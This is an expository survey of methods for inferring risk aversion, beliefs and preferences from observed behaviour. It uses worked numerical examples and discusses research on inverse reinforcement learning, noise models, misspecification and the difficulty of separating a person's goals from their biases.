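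The method recovered the passengers' policies to within about 1.3 percentage points on average. Passengers with greater loss aversion were more likely to accept the ride at every price, which makes sense because waiting made the trip less satisfying. The prices and travel times were real, but the passengers were simulated, so the test shows that the method can recover behaviour generated by its own model but doesn't show whether real passengers are loss-averse.

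*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2019), a shorter journal version, keeps only the grid test and lists estimating the reference point as an open question. That question matters for real passengers, who may compare the current fare with yesterday's fare, the normal price or the cost of a taxi.

### The risk aversion of a market

In finance, the observer can sometimes treat a whole market as the agent. A mean-variance investor with risk aversion a puts a fraction μ/(aσ²) of their wealth into stocks, where μ is the expected return above that of a safe investment and σ² is the variance of the return. If the average investor holds only stocks, this fraction is 1, so a = μ/σ². If μ is 6% and the standard deviation is 20%, a is 0.06/0.04, or 1.5. If investors actually expect only 3%, the same holdings imply an a of 0.75, so the inferred risk aversion depends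 on what the observer assumes investors believe.

Halperin and Feldshteyn (2018), in *Market Self-Learning of Signals, Impact and Optimal Trading*, extend this idea to many periods. Their agent represents all traders combined, who keep adjusting the market portfolio in response to shared signals such as news. Its trades move prices, an effect called market impact. The observer sees prices and signals but not rewards, and assumes the agent has a mean-variance goal and chooses with some randomness. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood gives the agent's risk aversion, its market impact and β, which Halperin and Feldshteyn interpret as the market's degree of rationality. They suggest monitoring β over time, although a change in β can be hard to distinguish from a change in risk aversion.

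The inferred risk aversion need not describe any actual trader. If investors with an a of 1 own half the money and investors with an a of 5 own the other half, together they hold the same portfolio as a single investor with an a of about 1.7. If the cautious investors sold all their holdings to the others, the market's apparent risk aversion would fall although nobody's attitude had changed. Halperin and Feldshteyn note that someone such as a regulator could apply the same approach to one trader, but would need that trader's private records.

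### Risk aversion and impatience

Most of these methods fix the discount factor in advance. *Inference of utilities and time preference in sequential decision-making* (2024), by Cao, Wu and Xu, treats it as unknown. As Lazzati and Metelli describe it, the model runs in continuous time and has two utility functions and a discount rate that can vary. Cao, Wu and Xu first solve the forward problem, where the utilities and discount rate are known, and then give conditions under which demonstrations are enough to identify them.

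Their utility functions apply to the reward at each moment instead of to the total. The curvature therefore also affects choices that involve no risk, because an agent with a concave utility prefers to spread rewards evenly over time. Consider a saver with power utility whose savings earn 10% a year. The saver does best by multiplying spending by (1.1 × γ)^(1/η) each year. A saver with η = 2 and γ = 0.95 increases spending by 2.2% a year, and so does a less risk-averse but more impatient saver with η = 1 and γ = 0.929.

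An observer who sees only this growth rate can't tell the two savers apart. But if the return rises to 20%, the first saver's spending will grow by 6.8% a year and the second's by 11.5%.

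## Telling risk aversion apart from noise, costs and beliefs

The two savers behaved identically until the return on their savings changed. An observer can tell risk aversion apart from noise, costs and beliefs in the same way, by looking for a change in conditions that should affect behaviour differently depending on which explanation is right.

### Cautious or inconsistent?

Suppose a person can have €50 for sure or an even chance of €150 or nothing, and takes the sure €50 60% of the time. The gamble is worth €75 on average, so a risk-neutral person who made no mistakes would always gamble. Let the utility of an amount x be x^a, so that a = 1 means risk neutrality and a smaller a means greater risk aversion. (In the power utility of the last section, a is 1 − η.) If the person follows the softmax formula, then

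β × (50^a − 0.5 × 150^a) = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41

This is one equation with two unknowns. It holds for a = 0.5 with β = 0.43, and also for a = 0.3 with β = 0.41. Asking the same question again would only measure the 60% more precisely.

Asking a second question with different odds does help. If the chance of winning €150 rises to 80%, a person with a = 0.5 should take the sure €50 24% of the time, and a person with a = 0.3 should take it 46% of the time. A person's frequencies on the two questions determine both a and β. With a hundred independent answers to each question, the estimate for a person with a = 0.5 would usually be within 0.1 of the truth. This works only if β is the same for both questions and the person believes the stated odds.

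### When greater risk aversion looks like less

An observer may instead fix β and attribute all differences between people to risk aversion. But a smaller a also brings all utilities closer together. In the original question, the sure €50 beats the gamble by 0.95 units of utility when a = 0.5. As a falls, the gap rises to 1.07 near a = 0.4 and then shrinks to 0.65 at a = 0.1. With β fixed at 0.43, the softmax formula predicts that a person with a = 0.1 will take the sure €50 only 57% of the time, less often than a person with a = 0.5. An observer who sees a frequency of 60% can't tell whether a is 0.5 or 0.27, even if they know β.

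This reversal depends partly on how the observer scales utility. Economists often use x^a/a instead of x^a, which represents the same preferences between gambles. In this example, dividing by a removes the reversal because the gap grows steadily as a falls. But if the losing prize is €1 instead of nothing, the reversal returns, with the gap peaking at about 1.64 near a = 0.25 and shrinking as the person becomes still more risk-averse.

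Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, proved that this problem is general among models that add an independent random error to the utility of each option, given power or exponential utility and payoffs of at least 1. For any two gambles where people with little risk aversion prefer one and people with more prefer the other, these models predict that beyond some level of risk aversion, a more risk-averse person is more likely to choose the riskier gamble.

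The main example is a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. Anyone whose risk aversion η is above 0.19 prefers the $5. With β = 1, the predicted chance of gambling falls to 22% at η = 0.75, then rises to 33% at η = 2 and 44% at η = 5, so the model predicts that an extremely risk-averse person would choose almost at random.

The reversal can begin at ordinary levels of risk aversion. In one question from a well-known experiment, people choose between a gamble that pays 3,850 or 100 with equal probability and one that pays 2,000 or 1,600 with equal probability. For this pair, the reversal begins at η = 0.29, so an observer who used only this question could never estimate a higher η by maximum likelihood, however cautious the person was.

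Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed the whole experiment, with its 253 participants. The standard model gave an average η of 0.66, while a model without the flaw gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The flaw can also affect estimates of impatience, but in this experiment those were almost the same under the two models, at 0.27 and 0.26.

### Two repairs

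Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, proposed dividing the difference in utility by the range of utilities at stake in the choice. The logarithm of the odds of taking the sure option becomes

λ × [ U(sure amount) − E[U(gamble)] ] / [ U(best outcome) − U(worst outcome) ]

where λ takes the place of β. The idea comes from research on perception, which found that listeners confuse two tones more often when an experiment includes a wider range of tones. Dividing by the range also cancels any arbitrary scaling of utility.

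Apesteguia and Ballester prefer to put the randomness in the person's risk aversion. In their random parameter model, η varies from choice to choice around the person's typical value, and each time the person chooses what is best for the current η. In the example, the sure €50 is better whenever η is above 0.37. A person with a higher typical η is above this threshold more often, so greater risk aversion always means choosing the sure option more often.

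The table compares the models, each set to give 60% at a = 0.5. The random parameter model uses a logistic distribution for the variation in η.

| a | Softmax with fixed β | Wilcox's rescaling | Random parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 61% | 68% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 76% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 89% | 84% |

Both repairs have limits. Wilcox's guarantee covers choices with three possible outcomes, and Apesteguia and Ballester show that it can fail when there are more. The random parameter model can't explain obvious mistakes. Nobody prefers €40 to €50 at any level of risk aversion, so the model gives a careless choice of €40 zero probability. An observer can allow for such mistakes by adding a small chance that the person picks at random, as Wilcox did when fitting his models to individual people.

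Wilcox's rescaling predicted choices better than both the standard models and a random parameter model on an experimental dataset that economists often use to compare such models. He also examined 53 people who had each made 500 choices. With the usual scaling of utility, those who seemed more risk-averse also seemed more precise, and the relationship was very regular. This is probably because utility curves flatten as risk aversion grows, so β has to rise to describe equally consistent choices. A high β is therefore weak evidence that someone is unusually rational.

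The choice of repair matters less when the questions are well designed. Suppose a person chooses between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They take the sure €50 60% of the time when the chance of winning is 50%, and 24% of the time when it is 80%. Softmax and Wilcox's rescaling both give a = 0.5, and the random parameter model gives 0.52.

### Random errors that pass for risk aversion

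Completely random answers can look like a risk preference. Suppose an experimenter offers ten choices between a safe gamble and a risky one, and the risky one improves with each choice. Someone who tosses a coin each time will pick the safe gamble five times on average. They will look slightly risk-averse if a risk-neutral person would pick the safe gamble in only the first four choices, but risk-seeking if a risk-neutral person would pick it in the first seven.

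This may explain why several experiments had suggested that people with lower cognitive ability are more risk-averse. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, tested a large sample of the Danish population with sets of choices in which random answers would bias the result in different directions. One kind of set produced a negative correlation between risk aversion and cognitive ability, and another produced a positive one. They conclude that cognitive ability is related to how randomly people choose, not to their attitude to risk. In an earlier working paper on the same experiment, Andersson and colleagues also fitted a model that let people differ in how noisily they chose, and found no significant relation between cognitive ability and risk aversion.

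An observer of everyday behaviour can't rebalance the choices in this way, so they may still mistake lapses such as the tired driver's for caution.

### A taste for gambles inside the noise model

A model of noise can also contain an attitude to risk that the observer never intended. To assign a probability to a whole trajectory, the original maximum entropy method multiplies the probability of the environment's random events by exp(total reward), so high-reward trajectories get more weight even when the agent reached them by luck.

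Suppose an agent can choose between a sure reward of 1.2 and an even chance of 0 or 2. The weight of the gamble is

0.5 × exp(0) + 0.5 × exp(2) = 4.19 = exp(1.43)

The model therefore treats the gamble as a sure reward of 1.43, although its average is 1. This is exponential utility with the sign of the risk aversion reversed. The model predicts that the agent will gamble 56% of the time, while a risk-neutral softmax agent with β = 1 would gamble 45%.

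An observer who uses the trajectory-level model will misread such an agent. If the observer knows the gamble's rewards but not the sure reward, they will infer from a gambling frequency of 45% that the sure reward is 1.63, when it is actually 1.2. The observer has assumed a taste for gambles that the agent doesn't have, so the agent seems to value the safe option for its own sake.

In this model, β also measures risk seeking. The agent values the gamble at (1/β) × log E[exp(βR)], where R is the gamble's reward. This value is 1.05 for β = 0.1 and 1.93 for β = 10, so raising β makes the agent both more reliable and more optimistic about the gamble's outcome.

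Causal entropy avoids the problem because its soft Bellman equation averages over chance events before applying the exponential. The gamble then has a value of 1 for every β. The two approaches agree if nothing in the environment is random.

### A higher cost or a dislike of risk?

Noise isn't the only thing that trades off against risk aversion. The driver who steers towards the centre of the lane corrected half the error at each step, u = −0.5x. In the noise-free case, with the weight on steering effort r equal to 1, this implied a weight of 0.5 on being off-centre (q). Now suppose that gusts of wind also push the car, so that

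x′ = x + u + w

where w is normally distributed with mean zero and variance v. A risk-neutral driver should steer exactly as before, because a gust adds the same expected cost whatever correction the driver makes.

A risk-averse driver may instead minimise

(2/θ) × log E[ exp( (θ/2) × total cost ) ]

where θ is the driver's risk aversion. This is exponential utility applied to costs. For small θ, it is roughly the average cost plus θ/4 times the variance of the cost, and as θ approaches zero it becomes the ordinary average.

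As in the noise-free case, let the future cost from position x be Px², leaving out a constant that doesn't affect steering. If the driver steers to position y, a risk-neutral driver assesses the future cost as Py². For the risk-averse driver, the formula for a normal distribution gives P*y² instead, where

P* = P / (1 − θvP)

Risk aversion makes P* larger than P, so the driver acts as if being off-centre in future will have a higher cost. The best correction satisfies u + P*(x + u) = 0, so the observed rule u = −0.5x requires P* = 1. The Bellman equation for this rule is P = q + 0.25 + 0.25P*, which gives P = q + 0.5.

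A risk-neutral driver fits with q = 0.5, since P and P* are then both 1. A driver with q = 0.3 and θv = 0.25 fits equally well, because P is 0.8 and 0.8/(1 − 0.25 × 0.8) = 1. Every q between 0 and 0.5 fits with some degree of risk aversion. This ambiguity is separate from reward shaping and would remain even if the observer knew that the cost had exactly this form.

The two drivers respond differently when the wind changes. The table shows the fraction of the error that each corrects at each step.

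| Variance of the gusts | Risk-neutral driver, q = 0.5 | Risk-averse driver, q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Half the original | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Original | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Double | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Triple | 0.50 | 0.96 |

Risk aversion has no effect on a calm day, so the driver's steering reveals q directly. The formula from the noise-free case, K²/(1 − K), gives 0.3 for K = 0.42. The increase in steering on a windy day then reveals θ. But if the variance rises to slightly more than three times its original level, the risk-averse driver's objective is infinite under every steering rule, so the model no longer predicts anything.

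The test assumes that gusts add the same noise however the driver steers. But human movements often become noisier as they become more forceful. If steering adds noise in this way, even a risk-neutral driver should steer more gently as the noise increases, because larger corrections add more error. A change in steering would then not prove that the driver cares about risk.

Beliefs are also hard to separate from risk aversion, because θ and v affect behaviour only through their product. In every row of the table, a driver who always thinks the variance is twice its true value will steer like one with twice the risk aversion. Changing the wind can show that a driver isn't risk-neutral, but measuring θ requires knowing how strong the driver thinks the gusts are.

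### What the agent can see

An agent may also behave cautiously because it can't see clearly. A driver who judges distances badly may leave a larger gap, or slow down to get a better look. An observer who assumes the driver sees everything would take this for a preference for large gaps or low speeds.

Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023) address this in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*. Their agent never sees its true position. It receives noisy measurements, combines them into a best estimate, and acts on that estimate. The observer sees the agent's movements but not its measurements, estimates or control signals. The method works as follows:

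1. Choose trial values for the costs and for the noise in the agent's senses and movements.
2. Work out how an agent with these values would update its estimate and act on it, using a linear approximation around the recorded movements.
3. At each step, predict the agent's next position together with its next estimate.
4. Compare the predicted position with the recorded one, then use the recorded position to revise the range of estimates the agent might have.
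5. Adjust the trial values to make the whole recording more probable, and repeat.

In the fourth step, which is the key one, the observer tracks what the agent probably believes, because it can't know for certain. For example, an agent that has drifted left without correcting probably thinks it is further right than it is.

Straub and colleagues tested the method on a task with a single light source. An agent has to reach a target in a room, and its measurements become less accurate with distance from the light. The agent first moves towards the light, away from the target, and approaches the target once it knows where it is. An observer could explain the detour by poor vision or by a liking for light.

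The two explanations imply different movements. Poor vision produces steering errors that grow with distance from the light, while an agent that only likes light should still steer accurately in the dark. The method recovered roughly the right values for both parameters from 100 simulated trajectories of an agent with no preference for light. A maximum causal entropy method, which had no model of what the agent could see, wrongly inferred that the agent preferred the brighter part of the room.

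They also compared the methods on four other simulated tasks. The table gives the median error of the estimated parameters, as a percentage of their true values, when the agent could see only part of what was happening.

| Task | Straub and colleagues' method | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with an arm | 11% | 93% |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
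| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

Some of this difference is unsurprising because the parameters include the agent's sensory noise, which the comparison method doesn't represent. The simulated agents also followed the model that Straub and colleagues' method assumes, so the results don't show how well it would work on people. The method requires knowing the form of the dynamics and the noise, and it becomes inaccurate when the agent's uncertainty isn't close to a normal distribution, for instance when the agent thinks it is in one of two separate places. Straub and colleagues also expect ambiguous solutions to be more common with more unknown parameters.

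The agent in these tests is uncertain, but it knows how unreliable its measurements are, and it is essentially risk-neutral. A person who dreads missing the target might spend longer near the light than their eyesight requires, and this model could explain the extra time only by poor vision or a liking for light.

### Beliefs when the reward is known

Mistaken beliefs are easier to infer when the observer already knows what the agent wants. In the research on professional tennis servers that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers set the reward to 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. The remaining unknown was how each server thought that serving to the receiver's left, right or body would affect the score.

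A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose that the next point decides the game, and that the server wins 60% of points when serving to the left and 65% when serving to the right. The server nevertheless serves to the left 60% of the time. Since a win is worth 1, the action value of each serve is just the server's believed chance of winning. With β = 10, the softmax formula gives

believed advantage of serving left = 0.1 × log(0.6/0.4) = 0.04

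The server believes that serving left wins about four percentage points more often, when it wins five points less often. With β = 20, the believed advantage would be two points. The observer can tell the direction of the mistake without knowing β, but needs β to measure its size.

Risk aversion can't explain the server's choice, because it makes no difference when there are only two possible outcomes. The scoring rules of tennis therefore remove both unknown costs and risk aversion from the problem. The observer still learns only the differences between believed chances, so the researchers also had to restrict the form that beliefs could take.

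The first step is to establish that the servers make mistakes at all. Varying the direction of a serve is sensible because it keeps the receiver guessing, but if both players mix their shots perfectly, every way of serving should give the same chance of winning the game. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction with shot-by-shot records of professional matches and rejected it. They then calculated each server's best strategy by dynamic programming and found that it would significantly increase most elite servers' chance of winning.

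The diagnosis depends on the assumption that servers care only about winning the current game. A player who avoids a tiring serve to save energy for the next set would have a cost that a reward based only on winning the game leaves out, and the observer would mistake that cost for a false belief. Hardly any choice on the road has an objective as clear as winning a game.

### Designs that separate the causes

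Some models include several causes at once. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) compared 13 families of methods for learning from behaviour. None of them combines random actions, personal beliefs about how the world works and uncertainty about those beliefs. Their own framework includes all three, along with limits on how much information the agent can process. But a more general model doesn't add evidence, so many combinations of risk aversion and noise would still fit the person who took the sure €50 in 60% of choices equally well.

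Researchers can tell these explanations apart by varying the conditions so that each one predicts a different pattern. For example, four drivers each make a one-off choice between staying far from the leader and staying near. Staying far costs 1, while staying near costs nothing unless the leader brakes, which happens 30% of the time.

- The first driver finds an emergency very costly (5), while the others give it a cost of 2.5.
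- The second is risk-averse and minimises CVaR at 50%, which doubles the weight on braking to 0.6.
- The third wrongly believes that the leader brakes 60% of the time.
- The fourth is risk-neutral and has correct beliefs but chooses very noisily, with β = 0.5. The others have β = 2.

The table shows how often each driver drops back.

| Condition | High cost | Risk aversion | Mistaken belief | Noise |
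|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original situation | 73% | 73% | 73% | 47% |
| Driver learns that the chance of braking is 30% | 73% | 73% | 38% | 47% |
| Leader is certain to brake, and dropping back costs 3 | 98% | 27% | 27% | 44% |
| Leader is certain not to brake | 12% | 12% | 12% | 38% |

We can't tell the first three drivers apart in the original situation. If we tell them the true odds, only the one who was wrong about them will behave differently. When the drivers know the leader will brake, neither beliefs about the odds nor risk aversion can matter, so their choice shows whether avoiding an emergency is worth 3 to them. When they know the leader won't brake, dropping back is a mistake, and how often they do it reveals β.

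The cost of dropping back in the third condition has to be well chosen. If it were still 1, all four drivers would usually drop back, and the observer would learn little about whether an emergency costs 2.5 or 5. Situations where the leader may or may not brake can help to find the right range. When dropping back costs 1, a reliable risk-neutral driver who knows the odds will start doing so once the chance of braking passes 20% if an emergency costs 5, or 40% if it costs 2.5. If this driver always knew in advance whether the leader would brake, both emergency costs would lead to the same behaviour.

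Real people are likely to combine these causes, so the observer has to estimate how much each contributes. That takes at least as many informative conditions as there are unknowns, and the unknowns have to stay the same across conditions. These requirements may not be met, because drivers may not believe the odds they are told, or may pay more attention when they know the leader will brake. Raising the stakes doesn't always reveal noise, because the predicted effect depends on the noise model. Softmax predicts fewer mistakes when every payoff doubles, but Wilcox's rescaling with power utility predicts no change.

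An observer who can't run experiments has to rely on natural variation, such as how the same commuter travels in calm and windy weather, or before and after a traffic warning. Even with ideal variation, the observer has to assume something about how the agent turns costs and beliefs into choices, because any reward can fit the behaviour if the observer allows every form of irrationality.

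## Learning human preferences from behaviour

When a machine will act on a reward inferred from a person's behaviour, the observer has to decide which parts of that behaviour express what the person wants and which parts are mistakes. Accurate predictions aren't enough, because a car could predict its owner's every action and still pursue the wrong goal on the owner's behalf.

### Any reward fits some way of choosing

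*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward and a planner. The planner turns the reward into a policy, and it includes all the person's biases and errors. The paper assumes that the observer already knows the full policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, so more observation would add nothing. The remaining task is to split the policy into a reward and a planner.

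Their first premise is that any reward is compatible with any observed policy, because some planner would produce that policy regardless of the reward. The table gives four explanations for a driver who always stays near the leader.

| Reward | Planner | What a machine with this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| True costs: 1 for staying far, 4 for an emergency | Picks the best action | Stay near |
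| Reversed: gains of 1 for staying far, 4 for an emergency | Picks the worst action | Stay far |
| Zero everywhere | Stays near out of habit | Anything |
| 1 for staying near, 0 otherwise | Picks the highest immediate reward | Stay near, whoever is in front |

The second explanation is the most dangerous, because a machine that adopted the reversed reward would choose the worst actions available, judged by the driver's true costs. The softmax model has the same ambiguity, because changing the sign of both β and every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Observers exclude the reversed reward by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what is better for them.

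Reward shaping also leaves many rewards that fit the driver's behaviour, but the observer can narrow those down by watching the driver behind a different leader. That doesn't help here, because a driver with the reversed reward and the reversed planner makes the same choices behind every leader. If the observer can't rule out any reward, then for any policy the machine follows, there is a reward under which it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose under any reward.

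### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the true pair

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Their argument has four steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, and this takes very little code. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
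2. The third and fourth explanations in the table need only the policy and a few more lines of code, so they are among the simplest pairs.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes little more than two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one.
4. The true pair includes a great deal of information that the policy doesn't, such as how strong each bias is. It is therefore more complex than the pairs in the second step.

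The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express these operations briefly. Someone could design a language in which the true pair had a one-character name, but they would have to know the true pair first.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the fourth step but don't prove it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to include many such details. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple rule for separating goals from errors. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on this step. Even if the true pair were the simplest, the reversed pair would be almost as simple, so an observer guided by simplicity would have little reason to prefer either.

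Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the simple but wrong pairs of planner and reward still score well when the measure also includes running time. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude the standard examples of these pairs, but not mixtures of them.

People judge each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour, called normative assumptions. One possible source of these assumptions is how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites. Someone who could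 follow her reasoning would know which reward she had, provided they understood what each part of the reasoning stood for.

### Learning biases from several tasks

If the observer has to make some assumptions, they can look for modest ones. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and tried to learn the planner from data. To exclude the reversed reward, they also assumed either that the observer already knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, learning starts from a planner trained to imitate perfect choices.

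They tested the idea on 12 simulated demonstrators moving through random 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator planned perfectly. Two valued the near future too highly, one looked only a few steps ahead, and two misjudged the chance of slipping. The other six were copies of these with softmax noise added. The table shows the share of the maximum possible reward that a machine earned by planning perfectly with the inferred reward.

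| How the observer models the planner | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, assumes optimal choices | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Neural network, assumes softmax choices | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Neural network, learns from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Neural network, learns from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Neural network, learns from a random start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
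| Exact planning algorithm, assumes near-optimal choices | 96% | 48% | 72% |

The version with a random start shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The rewards it inferred were almost useless, yet it predicted the demonstrators' moves in new grids better than the version with a near-optimal start. For the perfect demonstrator, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% for the near-optimal start. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that the observer has found the right reward.

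Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the planner is small compared with the loss from using a neural network, which plans only approximately. For the perfect demonstrator, the exact algorithm earned 98% and the network trained on known rewards earned 87%. But the exact algorithm's advantage disappears when demonstrators are noisy, so learning the planner is the safer choice if the observer doesn't know how noisy a person is.

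Starting from the assumption that demonstrators were near-optimal worked partly because Shah and colleagues had built competent ones. They did not test people, whose biases may differ between tasks. A driver who plans well in traffic may plan badly for retirement, and an observer who used a model of the driver's planning in traffic to interpret their savings would then misjudge their preferences.

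### Which errors in the assumed planner matter

Any planner the observer assumes will be somewhat wrong, so the size of the resulting error in the inferred reward matters. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the assumed planner are harmless when the observer has unlimited data and places no restrictions on the reward.

| What the observer gets wrong | What is still certain about the inferred reward |
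|---|---|
| The value of β in a softmax model | It ranks all policies correctly |
| The form of the noise, when the best action is still the most likely one in every state | It has the right best policies, if the observer assumes softmax with the ordinary Q |
| Assumes an optimal agent, but the agent isn't | Nothing |
| The discount factor γ | Nothing |
| The transition probabilities | Nothing |

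The guarantee for β holds only in the environment where the observer watched the person. With the cost of staying far fixed at 1, assuming β = 5 instead of 10 lowered the inferred cost of an emergency from 4.0 to 3.3. Staying near is better behind the original leader at either cost. But behind a leader who brakes 40% of the time, a machine that used 3.3 would still stay near, which has a true value of −10.6, compared with −10 for staying far.

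The second guarantee holds for almost any pattern of random lapses, but not for a strong bias. A driver who wrongly believes that the leader brakes half the time drops back in 97% of cruising steps, so the driver's most likely action is the wrong one. The observer would then infer that this driver is better off hanging back.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how large the errors in the inferred reward can be. Their distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They proved that any error in the discount factor γ or the transition probabilities, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5 in any environment where actions make a difference.

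A small error in the assumed discount factor γ can lead a machine to act against a person's preferences. Suppose a commuter can take a detour that costs c now and brings a benefit b one step later. The commuter's true discount factor is 0.9, and their choices show that the detour is better by 1 unit, so 0.9b − c = 1. An observer who thinks that γ is 0.91 might infer b = 1,000 and c = 909, which fit the choices because 910 − 909 = 1. With the true discount factor, these values make the detour worse by 9, so a machine that used them would avoid the detour that the commuter prefers.

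The observer could choose such large numbers because the commuter's choices depended only on the difference between cost and benefit. If the observer had known that the detour cost nothing at the start, the inferred benefit would have been 1.10 instead of 1.11. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results. For the two-state driver, too, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 changed the inferred cost of an emergency only from 4.0 to 3.7 when the other two costs were fixed.

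Errors in the transition probabilities work in much the same way. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent that tries to go right on a slippery grid is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Its expected reward is 1 if each of these moves earns 1, but also if moving straight right earns −1 and each diagonal move earns 2. On a grid that isn't slippery, going right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

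They also proved that a tiny change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward, because two agents with very weak but opposite preferences both choose almost at random. Ruling out rewards that are small overall doesn't help, since a reward can be large overall even when the part that affects behaviour is small.

### Smaller errors on average

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by studying average errors as well as the worst case. In the worst case, when actions are continuous, a demonstrator who differs very slightly from the assumed model can still lead the observer to infer a badly wrong reward. But this demonstrator has to behave strangely at exactly the actions the observer happened to record. In their example, one narrow band of actions becomes a billion times more likely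 when the unknown reward parameter is below 0.001.

They exclude such cases by requiring the logarithm of each choice probability to be concave in the reward parameters θ. The average squared error in θ is then at most

(2/c) × average KL divergence between the true and assumed policies

where c measures how strongly the logarithms curve, and KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Halving the error in the assumed planner therefore halves this limit. Roughly, their condition means that if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further can't reverse that preference.

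Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. Softmax with a fixed β also violates it when the unknown parameter is risk aversion, because the predicted chance of gambling first falls and then rises as risk aversion grows. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover one of the main quantities this kind of observer is meant to infer.

The limits for particular biases can also be very loose. For the two-state driver who thinks the leader brakes half the time, the formula for mistaken beliefs gives an upper limit of 6,400 on the KL divergence, when the true value is at most 1.5.

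The researchers also tested the idea in simulated grids and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how the player flew. Ten people played, and they often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then gradually made the observer's assumed planner more like it. The error in the inferred position fell steadily, and no small error in the planner caused a large error in the inferred reward.

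This is encouraging, but the position of the pad was the only unknown. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, which may be small even if two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. The two sets of results are compatible, because a roughly correct planner is enough when the observer already knows most of the reward, but an observer who knows nothing about it can't rely on a planner that is even slightly wrong.

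### Biases that reveal more

A person's biases can help an observer infer their preferences, if the observer models the biases correctly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person standing near a hole, with two rewards within reach whose sizes the observer doesn't know. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so the observer learns nothing about them. An optimist heads for the larger reward despite the risk, and so reveals to the observer that it is larger.

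Suppose the rewards are 1 and 4, falling in carries a penalty of 10, and the true chance of falling in on the way to either reward is 50%. Neither reward is then worth the risk. An optimist who puts the chance at 5% expects to gain 0.45 from going for the smaller reward and 3.3 from going for the larger, and so goes for the larger.

The same behaviour would mislead an observer who assumes the person is rational. At even odds of falling, only a reward above 10 would justify the risk, so the observer would infer a reward at least two and a half times the true value of 4. The bias is useful only if the observer knows which bias it is, and the person's behaviour at the hole isn't enough to identify it.

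### Predicting people who face risk

Studies of people give some idea of how much modelling risk aversion improves predictions. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues compared a softmax model based on average rewards with one based on cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory. They asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Stopping meant a late-return fee, while driving on meant a $500 ticket if the light turned red.

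When the light had a 95% chance of turning red, most participants stopped, which was the better choice, and the prospect-theory and softmax models fitted equally well. Most also stopped when the chance was only 5%, although driving on was better on average. Across all conditions, the logarithm of the KL divergence between predicted and actual choices was −5.7 for the prospect-theory model and −3.3 for the softmax model (lower is better).

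In a second task, participants chose which of two towers of cups to build with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Online, 84% of participants chose the stable tower. The softmax model can never predict that most people will choose the option with the lower average, so its closest possible prediction was an even split. Its score was −1.3 and the other model's was −8.7, where lower is better.

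These scores overstate the advantage of the prospect-theory model. Kwon and colleagues tested each model on the same choices they had fitted it to, and a model with several extra parameters can easily match a single percentage. The participants may also have been cautious for another reason, since the listed payoffs included only money and some people dislike running a red light even when they expect no ticket.

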